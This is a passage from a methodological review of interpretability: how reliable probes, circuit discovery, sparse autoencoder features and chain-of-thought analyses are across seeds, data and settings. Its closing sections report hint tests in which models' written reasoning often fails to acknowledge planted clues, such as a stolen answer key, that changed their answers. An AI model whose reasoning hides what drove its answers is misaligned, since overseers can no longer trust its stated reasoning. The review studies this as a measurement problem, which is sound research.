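Selectivity can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Activations that preserve word identity make random labels easier to learn, so a model may have low selectivity even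 if it also encodes parts of speech well.

### Description length

Voita and Titov proposed another approach in 2020, which scores a probe by how far it compresses the labels. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The better the probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs, but the sender must also transmit the probe. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, use a version in which the total length is

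L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y|x)] + KL(β‖γ).

The first term is the code length of the labels y given the activations x, averaged over β, the trained probe's distribution of weights. The second is the code length of the probe, which grows as β moves away from γ, a distribution fixed in advance that gives higher probability to weights near zero. Memorising an arbitrary label for every word takes many precise weights, which makes the second term large.

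A second version sends the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each one. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, which take one bit each to send without a probe. With model A, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after 100 examples, so each later label takes log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and the total is about 237 bits. With model B, the probe is no better than guessing until it has seen 500 examples, after which it predicts as well as A's probe, and the total is about 576 bits. The final accuracies are the same, but the property is easier to extract from A. Arbitrary labels, which a probe can only memorise, take many bits to send because the labels of earlier words do not help to predict the label of a new one.

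Code lengths are comparable only if the data and the coding scheme are the same. Even then, it helps to compare them with the code length for an untrained model. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probes on untrained BERT models already had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 60 percent for parts of speech and for identifying which expressions refer to the same thing, so they report code length as a percentage of the untrained model's.

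### What recent studies use

Control tasks and description length both remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies Hewitt and Liang's original control task to parts of speech, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still recommends control tasks as a baseline. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a study of 50 training runs, uses description length.

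Other researchers design the control around a specific shortcut that a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) was higher than this control's by 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

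Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, do not use random labels. They probe 16 models for properties such as a word's last letter, keep every test word out of the training set, and subtract the score of simple predictors that use only facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. Activations at the end of a sentence that merely mentioned a word seemed to retain information about its last letter when the baseline was always guessing the most common answer, but that information largely disappeared when the simple predictors were the baseline.

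### How many examples a comparison needs

Zhu and colleagues compare two probes with McNemar's test, which considers only the test items that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If A alone is right on b items and B alone on c, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c).

Suppose model A answers 30 more items correctly than model B out of 1,000. If A alone is right on 90 items and B alone on 60, χ² is 6.0 and p is 0.014. If those counts are 250 and 220, χ² is 1.9 and p is 0.17, even though the difference in accuracy is still 3 points.

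Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 at a significance level of 0.05 takes roughly 7.8ψ/δ² test items, where ψ is the share of items on which exactly one of the two probes is right and δ is the difference in their accuracy. If ψ is 15 percent, a 3-point difference takes about 1,300 items to detect, and a 1-point difference takes about 11,800.

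Zhu and colleagues measured power by repeatedly drawing subsets of a large dataset. To distinguish BERT from GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, on the tense of a sentence, 1,024 test items were too few but 4,096 were enough. On another task, where BERT and a deliberately damaged copy differed by about 13 points, 256 were enough. They also recommend training-set sizes based on a theoretical bound, but the measured power is a safer guide because their formula undercounts the possible classifiers. For a probe with D + 1 weights of 32 bits each, it gives 2³² × (D + 1) instead of 2 to the power 32(D + 1).

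Many comparisons use far less data. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared seven models on 48 sentences in three languages. The best probe scored 0.938 on a small Qwen3 model and 0.833 on its instruction-tuned version, a difference of five sentences. Even if the first probe was right on every sentence the second got right, an exact McNemar's test would give p = 0.06.

The amount of data used to train a probe can also create or hide a difference between networks. Hewitt and Liang cite Zhang and Bowman's finding that probes on trained and untrained networks performed almost equally well with plenty of training data, but probes on trained networks did much better when there was less. A researcher who tests only one training size could therefore reach either conclusion.

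### Probe seeds and activation width

A probe's random seed matters little when data are plentiful. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) reports that refitting a linear probe with six to ten seeds changed its score by at most 0.0007 in networks trained on the board game Othello and similar tasks. But with only 48 sentences, Lu and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.064 over three probe seeds. If two equally good models both had a standard deviation of 0.064, the difference between single fits would have a standard deviation of 0.09, so a gap of 0.10 would not be unusual.

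A model's activations vary slightly with the hardware used to extract them. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that extracting activations again on different hardware reproduces its probe scores only to within about 0.02 AUROC, because low-precision arithmetic varies between generations of chips. Researchers who extract one model's activations on older chips and another's on newer ones could mistake this variation for a difference between the models.

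Activation width affects the probe's capacity. A linear probe for 45 parts of speech has 34,605 parameters if the activations have 768 dimensions and 184,365 if they have 4,096. The wider model's probe can memorise more, but with little data it can also overfit more, so the difference in width can bias a comparison towards either model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fits probes with 2,049 parameters to 64 examples and notes that accuracy may stay high in these conditions while the direction the probe finds is mostly noise. It therefore resamples the examples 200 times and calls a direction stable if its average cosine similarity to the original exceeds 0.8. This is a lenient check, because each resample shares many examples with the original set.

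### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often probe every layer and report the highest score, which tends to be too high because it is partly due to chance. Suppose the true accuracy is 80 percent at every layer and the test set has 200 items. Each measured score then has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best of 12 layers would average 84.6 percent and the best of 50 would average 86.4. A 50-layer model would appear 1.8 points better than a 12-layer model only because it has more layers. In practice, errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

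*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures this inflation in models of brain-wave recordings. Selecting the layer on separate validation data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In nine of 36 cases, a middle layer that had seemed better than the output layer turned out to be worse. Acharya and colleagues found less inflation, between 0.001 and 0.019, with 800 examples per task and 12 layers from every model. Lu and colleagues take the highest score across all layers and several combinations of word positions, and acknowledge that this makes their scores optimistic.

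### Probes across pretraining seeds

Probe results can vary in all these ways even if the language models never change. To support a claim about training recipes, researchers also have to probe several training runs of each recipe. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did this for nine language tasks with five of the BERT models that Sellam and colleagues trained from different seeds. They found only minor differences in probe performance between seeds, and the depth at which the information was easiest to read was also consistent.

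The probes' directions differed by more than 80 degrees between seeds. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the way models represent the information can vary substantially, but the angles alone can't establish that, because separately trained networks have no shared coordinate system. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are typically about 88 degrees apart, so even networks with the same internal structure in rotated coordinates would produce large angles. Researchers can compare probe directions from different runs only after aligning the activations.

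Van der Wal and colleagues probed ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that performance and code length on seven tasks were largely stable across seeds. Answers to individual multiple-choice questions were less consistent, with agreement with a reference run of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss and lower accuracy, so a researcher who trained only one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier.

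Both studies plot the spread between seeds without tabulating it, but other work gives numbers. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, the standard deviation of probe scores over three training seeds was at most 0.004. *Nanopath* (2026), a project that trains image models for pathology, found a pooled standard deviation of 0.0017 over three runs of each of two recipes, with probe randomness held fixed. It treats an improvement of 0.004 as reliable. When comparing one run of each recipe, 0.004 is only 1.7 standard deviations of the difference, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 9 percent of the time. Averaging several runs of each recipe would make the threshold stricter, and the Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues can account for variation across runs and test examples together.

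Models that score consistently across seeds on standard language tasks may vary more on other tests. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained five BERT models in each of two sizes and tested them for social stereotypes. These tests compare sentence probabilities or activations directly, without a trained probe. For the smaller size, one score for religious stereotypes averaged 68.9 percent with a standard deviation of 8.0 points across seeds, while accuracy on a sentiment task varied by 0.3 points. On some tests, two seeds led to opposite conclusions.

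### Decodable information may not be used

A probe difference that passes all these checks shows that a property is easier to decode from one model than from the other, but not that either model uses it. For example, a network could copy a word's part of speech into a unit that no later layer uses. A probe would find the copy, even though deleting it would not change the network's output.

Lu and colleagues found a large gap between decoding and behaviour. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one leaving, although Mary is the nearer noun. On questions about sentences like this, the small instruction-tuned Qwen3 model favoured the correct noun only 25 percent of the time, while a probe identified it from the activations 90 percent of the time. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few sentences, and choosing the best layer raises the probe score, but these problems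 are unlikely to explain a 65-point gap.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examines the wrong answers of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model at different stages of training. In some cases, a probe identified the correct answer, but the model gave it less than a one-in-six probability among six options. The number of such cases rose from 64 to 147 over training. The model therefore did not always use the information better when a probe could decode it better, although the paper notes that the model's full set of output scores might still reflect that information.

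A low probe score is equally ambiguous. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that their linear probes stayed near chance on a question-answering task, and they attribute this to the limits of linear probes. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change or remove the relevant activations and see whether the model's answers change.

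## How much circuits and sparse features vary

Researchers look for circuits by changing a network's activations and measuring the effect on its output, which a probe cannot measure. In a language model, a circuit's components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the activations at each word separately. The connections between components are called edges. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, and a circuit may contain from a handful to several thousand.

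### How researchers find a circuit

A common test task uses prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Each prompt has a corrupted version in which a third name replaces the second "John", so nothing favours Mary over John. Researchers measure the model's preference as the difference between its raw scores (logits) for the two names.

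The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence but gives one edge the activation it had on the corrupted sentence. This is called patching. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the edge's score as the resulting change in the output. In simplified notation,

S(e) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x)),

where x is the original input, x′ is the corrupted one, Mₑ(x) is the activation that edge e carries on x, and Y is the model's preference. If the preference is normally 3.0 and falls to 1.8 after patching, the score is −1.2, so the edge carries information that favours Mary.

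To turn the scores into a circuit, the researcher averages each edge's score over many inputs, keeps the edges whose averages are furthest from zero, and removes any that no longer connect to the rest.

Computing exact scores takes two passes through the model for every edge and input, or about 65 million passes for GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences. Most researchers therefore estimate the scores from gradients. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in an edge's activation between the two sentences by the gradient at that edge. It scores every edge at once, but it assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the activation changes. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and original inputs, much as integrated gradients does for attributions.

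The corrupted input affects what the scores measure, as the baseline does in attribution. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 small's inputs with random noise instead of a different name, the circuit they found depended on how strong the noise was.

### Resampling the inputs

An edge's score can vary widely from one input to the next. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

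Keeping only the top-scoring edges magnifies this variation. Suppose the standard deviation of each edge's score across inputs equals its mean, and the researcher averages over 100 inputs. Each average then has a standard error of 10 percent of the mean. If two edges differ in true importance by 10 percent and their errors are independent, they will come out in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. When the cutoff falls between them, this small error in the scores puts the wrong edge in the circuit.

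Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used three tasks: the one with names, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year ("Greater-Than"). For each model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap resamples (data sets of the same size as the original, sampled from it with replacement) and searched for a circuit in each. They also tried fresh data sets and paraphrased prompts.

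| What changed | Mean Jaccard index between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Fresh data set | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72 percent of their edges. The index varied widely around its average. Every resample gave the same circuit for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, but the index for the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than was 0.33, so two circuits of equal size shared about half their edges.

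The three averages do not cover the same cases. The detailed results include eight combinations of model and task for the first two rows but only five for paraphrasing, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. On those five, the averages are 0.43 for bootstrap resamples, 0.75 for fresh data sets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

Bootstrap resamples surprisingly gave less consistent circuits than fresh data sets. On the task with names, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits had an error of 0.66 with bootstrap resamples and 0.15 with fresh data sets. The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data, so the two should give similar results if the data sets are alike in size and content, and resampling alone would not usually produce such a gap. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise, but the data sets may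 also have differed in other ways.

The overlap between circuits from the same model is the baseline for judging the overlap between circuits from two models. On Greater-Than, the bootstrap averages for overlap within a model were 0.42 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.33 for its instruction-tuned version. If a circuit from each model had an overlap index of 0.35 with each other, that would be no evidence that instruction tuning had changed how the model does the task. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and few of their bootstrap results reach it.

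### Changing the settings

Circuits can change even more when the researcher keeps the same data but changes the method. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama and compared each resulting circuit with the median of the seven. The lowest Jaccard index was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on the task with names.

These circuits were tiny. Their reported sizes imply that an overlap of 0.071 is one shared edge out of 14 distinct ones, and 0.086 is three out of 35. On the task with names, both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69 percent of inputs, so neither was a good account of how the model does the task. The Greater-Than result is more troubling, because two nearly separate circuits each matched the model's answer on about 80 percent of inputs. They could be incompatible explanations that fit equally well, or incomplete parts of a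 larger mechanism.

Some edges recur across settings. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small while varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges ever appeared, and the most common one was in 91.5 percent of the circuits. A claim about an edge that recurs this often is much safer than a claim about a whole circuit.

### A more stable score

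Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to how EAP-IG uses gradients. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's activation, even if most of that change happens where the gradient is zero. Their alternative, CEAP, computes conductance by multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step and summing the products.

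The difference can reverse the order of two edges, as in this example adapted from their proof. Edge A's activation rises by 1, 3 and 1 over three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Edge B's activation rises by 1 at each step, with a gradient of 1 throughout.

| Edge | Actual effect | CEAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

CEAP gives both effects exactly, while EAP-IG ranks the wrong edge first. The proof covers only outputs that are sums of separate branches, so it does not guarantee correct rankings throughout a real network.

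Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG on four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. For each task, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 inputs from about 10,000 and used each to search for circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across subsamples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful to the full model.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that conductance and EAP-IG-type scores "seem to strongly agree" on a standard benchmark. That does not contradict Wu and colleagues, because the benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour rather than how much the circuit changes with new data. Arora and colleagues also scored whole components instead of edges. Still, the result suggests that switching to conductance will not always make much difference.

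### The disagreement about paraphrasing

Méloux and colleagues found that circuits overlapped more under paraphrasing than under any other change to the data, whereas Wu and colleagues concluded that different sentence templates activate different circuits. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 version of the Méloux paper as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, but the 2026 version reports an average overlap of 0.799.

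Méloux and colleagues average scores over a data set before they select a circuit. If each paraphrased data set contains a similar mix of wordings, the averages can be similar even when individual wordings use different edges. Wu and colleagues instead find a circuit for each sentence and compare these circuits. In GPT-2 small, the subject-verb circuits fell into two groups by template, with a lot of overlap within each group and almost none between them.

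Many of their subject-verb templates are also not paraphrases in the ordinary sense. "The senators like to watch television shows and" needs a second verb that agrees with "senators", while "The teachers the parent" needs a verb that agrees with the nearer noun, "parent". A model might reasonably process these constructions differently, and this was the one task Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. But grammar probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits on the task with names, where the templates are much closer in meaning.

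The studies also differ in their scoring methods and circuit sizes. The Llama circuits whose sizes Méloux and colleagues report have 3 to 33 edges, while Wu and colleagues often use hundreds or thousands. Small circuits keep only the strongest edges, and different wordings may be more likely to share those. Comparing averaged and single-sentence circuits on the same paraphrases with the same score would show how much each difference matters, but nobody has done this yet.

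Wu and colleagues give one example in which the template changes the effect of an intervention. When they applied the circuit from the sentence about senators to the sentence about teachers, the model went from favouring the correct verb form by 0.12 in probability to favouring the wrong one by 0.22. The circuits for the two sentences had a Jaccard index of only 0.13.

They also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, which other researchers had hoped would have simpler circuits. On a task of closing quotation marks in code, the average overlap between circuits for different templates was 0.31 for one of these models and 0.37 for an ordinary model with similar performance. Random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.03, so the circuits for different templates did share some components. Researchers comparing two models should therefore use the same templates for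 both and check whether the difference appears within each template.

### Faithfulness on single inputs

A circuit can be faithful on average but appear to fail badly on particular inputs. Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is largely benign because of how researchers calculate faithfulness. The score is how far the circuit's output moves between the corrupted and original inputs, divided by how far the full model's output moves, so a perfect circuit scores 1.

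If the full model's output moves by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.70, faithfulness is 1.4. If they move by 0.01 and 0.21, faithfulness is 21. The circuit is off by 0.20 in both cases, but the second score looks much worse because faithfulness divides by the change in the full model's output, which is tiny there. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from inputs on which the full model's output hardly moved. The absolute error tended to be larger on inputs where the output moved a lot.

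They prefer to fix this by adding up the movements over all inputs before dividing, so that a few tiny denominators cannot dominate the result. This makes the average more reliable, but it could hide real failures on inputs where the model's preference is weak. Also reporting the absolute errors would reveal those failures.

### When the circuit method has a seed

Some methods learn the scores by training, which adds the explainer seed as a source of variation. Matryoshka attribution, introduced by Arora and colleagues, repeatedly picks a random circuit size, mostly replaces the activations of components outside the circuit with those from the corrupted input, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original output. The main performance measure combines faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, and higher is better.

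Arora and colleagues trained the scores with three seeds for each of 12 combinations of model and task, keeping the language model the same across seeds. In nine combinations, the standard deviation was at most 0.031. But for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the three-seed mean was 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.43. The seed used for the headline results scored 2.99, so the other two must have averaged about 2.25.

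The headline score exceeds the mean by 0.49, more than Matryoshka attribution's average lead of 0.44 over node pruning, its closest competitor among methods trained once per task. The overall ranking is not in doubt, because Matryoshka attribution beat node pruning on all 12 combinations. But using one seed to compare Llama with another model on ARC-Challenge could have given a badly misleading result. A second measure, based on how often the circuit prefers the correct answer, had a standard deviation of only 0.008 on the same task, so stability on one measure does not guarantee stability on another.

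### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Every sparse autoencoder has an explainer seed too. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of feature activations z, most of which are zero. Its decoder then multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction ĥ. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, give the standard training loss, which in this notation is

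L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activations. A larger λ reduces the number of active features but worsens the reconstruction. TopK autoencoders replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the k largest feature activations for each input.

Neither version requires the features to be the ones the model uses. Many dictionaries can achieve almost the same loss, and the random starting weights influence which one training produces.

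### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They paired the features using an algorithm that maximizes average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same match and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

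Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42 percent of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

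An unmatched feature could still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. If the two autoencoders had come from different models, a researcher might have concluded that only one model had learned about this kind of citation.

A larger replication found more recurrence. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of the other autoencoders. This does not necessarily contradict the 42 percent figure, since Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and a different model, and required only the decoder directions to match.

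Recurrence also depends on the type of autoencoder. These results are for about 60 active features per input:

| Type | Variance explained | Features that almost never recur | Features that almost always recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

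"Almost never" means in at most 5 percent of the other autoencoders, and "almost always" means in at least 95 percent. In this table, the autoencoder types that reconstruct the activations better are less consistent. More training improves consistency only up to a point. After training on ten billion words and word fragments, about 8 percent of the TopK features still almost never recurred.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the recurring features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features were also more likely to mention surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of them, compared with 11.3 percent of descriptions of recurring features.

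Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable features often divide up the same information in different ways. Just as a flat map can be drawn with different pairs of perpendicular axes, two autoencoders may learn different axes for the same region of activation space. In a synthetic test, 80 features with independent directions recurred almost every time, while 20 that lay in a single plane recurred only about 25 percent of the time. In GPT-2, the directions of unstable features from one autoencoder also accounted well for those from another. But these directions spread over roughly 60 percent of the available dimensions, so considerable overlap would occur by chance. The researchers acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature.

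All these figures come from retraining the autoencoder on a single language model, so they leave out any variation from retraining the language model itself. Cosine similarity between features from two language models means as little as it does for probe directions. Researchers must instead match features by when they activate, or train one dictionary, such as a crosscoder, on both models. In either case, they need to know how many features would fail to match if both autoencoders were trained on the same model.

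### Sparse features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. For each sampled feature, a language model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature, then used that description to predict which words in other passages activated it.

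In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The difference between the two was larger for the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between words and activations.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already in the text. A feature that responds only to the word "lion" is easy to describe, but even an untrained network can keep "lion" distinct from other words. Features in random models tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Two models can therefore both have easily described features that reveal little about what either model learned.

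Recurrence separated trained from random networks more clearly than description scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the descriptions could still score well. Recurrence is therefore a useful check alongside description quality, though a feature that recurs may still have no effect on the model's answers.

### Making features more consistent

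Several recent methods aim to make features depend less on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues list proposals from 2025 that tie features to examples in the data, arrange them in a fixed order, or train on text the model generated. They themselves pool features from several autoencoders, remove duplicates, and use the ones that recur most to initialise a new autoencoder. After brief further training, the new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as a standard one.

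*Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being independent. Its modified training increased the similarity between seeds for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. Compared with the average of six types of autoencoder, this method improved the consistency of feature directions by 17.6 percent and of feature activations by 35.9 percent. It also recovered the true features almost perfectly in 16 synthetic settings, which is stronger evidence than consistency alone.

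Consistency figures from different papers are hard to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, filters out features whose encoder and decoder directions barely align and treats opposite directions as a match. Either choice can raise the reported consistency even when training is unchanged.

Reusing a seed can also make autoencoders' features more consistent. Google DeepMind initialised every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably contributed to an earlier finding that features matched well between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Researchers testing whether two models share features should therefore vary the autoencoder's seed within each model, even if they downloaded ready-made autoencoders.

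## How much written reasoning varies

Researchers need a model's activations to find its circuits or sparse features, which the developers of many leading models do not release. Outsiders often have only the reasoning a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought. They compare models by how often this text acknowledges something that influenced the answer, and by which strategies appear in it. Both results can vary a lot for the same model.

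### Hint tests

A hint test plants a clue in a question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of several hints pointing to the same wrong answer. For example, one hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that it came from a stolen answer key. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint, and it ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

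Each model's rate covers a different set of answers, because the hints did not influence every model on the same questions. The mix of hints can differ too. Across all 12 models, the models acknowledged in their reasoning 79.4 percent of the influential answer-key hints, but only 35.5 percent of the influential hints that told the model what it had supposedly answered before. Suppose two models both had these rates. If half of the first model's influenced answers came from each kind of hint, its overall rate would be 57 percent. If 90 percent of the second model's came from answer-key hints, its overall rate would be 75 percent. The 18-point gap would come entirely from the mix of hints that influenced each model, so it is safer to compare models on one kind of hint at a time.

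Some models also change their answers easily, so they sometimes switch to the hinted answer by chance. The hint didn't influence those switches, but the test still counts the reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning it.

### Comparing strategies

*Your thoughts tell who you are* (Chen, Mao et al., 2025) compared reasoning strategies without a preset list. A language model read two models' reasoning on the same question and listed the traits that distinguished them. It then labeled other texts for those traits, and a logistic regression used the labels to predict which model had written each text. Whenever a prediction was wrong, the language model proposed more traits. The method distinguished the smallest Qwen3 model from the largest with 80 to 93 percent accuracy, depending on the dataset, and did worse on models of similar size. According to the labels, smaller models were more likely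 to reason in circles.

High accuracy shows that the texts differ, but not that the labels describe them correctly. If the language model tended to call any long text circular, that label would separate a wordy model from a terse one just as well. Fifty percent is also the wrong baseline for a claim about model size, because a simple classifier could tell apart the attributions of digit networks that differed only in their random seed. A better baseline would be the method's accuracy on two training runs of the same recipe.

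### The hint and the prompt

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 39 percent in a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, who devised this set of hints, but 74.8 percent in Young's test. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and different labelling criteria. Rates also vary within a single study, depending on the kind of hint. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning acknowledged 24.2 percent of the professor hints that influenced it and 96.4 percent of the hints about an automated grading system.

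The results also depend on which text the researcher reads. Reasoning models write a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in 93.0 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's working texts and none of its answers, and in 99.3 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's working texts and 79.9 percent of its answers. If a developer hides the working text, outsiders can measure only the rate in the answers, which they can't fairly compare with the rate in another model's working texts.

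The size of the gap between two models' reasoning strategies can also depend on the instructions in the prompt. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, gave models inferences on which formal logic and common sense disagree. In classical logic, for instance, "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". When the prompt asked for everyday judgement, every model moved towards common sense, but two GPT-OSS models still showed little preference for it.

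### Sampling

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics package, warns that two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Young used temperature zero, which always takes the most probable next word, and ran each question once per condition, so the results cannot show how often a model would acknowledge the same hint over repeated runs.

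Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, sampled 128 answers to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k answers influenced by a hint would mention it. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, this probability approached 0.9 at k = 16 with a professor hint but hardly rose with a hint in the question's metadata. They interpret the first result as a sign that a single answer often leaves out an influence that the model could have reported.

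Chance could produce much the same contrast. On one set of science questions, Gemma acknowledged the professor hint in 17 percent of the individual answers it influenced and the metadata hint in 0.4 percent. If every answer independently had those chances, a set of 16 answers would include at least one acknowledgment 95 percent of the time for the professor hint and 7 percent of the time for the metadata hint. The measure can't fall as the number of samples, k, grows, so a rise is not evidence by itself. The average rate over many samples is easier to interpret when comparing models.

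Setting the temperature to zero removes the noise but can bias the average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true-or-false test where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions. Its average score is 2/3 at normal temperature. At temperature zero, every chance above 1/2 becomes 1 and every chance below 1/2 becomes 0, so the average rises to 3/4.

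Some measures barely depend on temperature. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" They looked for pairs on which a model tended to answer yes to both or no to both, with plausible reasoning each time. For GPT-4o-mini, 13.1, 13.7 and 12.7 percent of pairs met this test at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Individual pairs were less stable. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more answers from eight models with low rates of such pairs, an average of 76 percent of the flagged pairs still qualified.

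### The labeller

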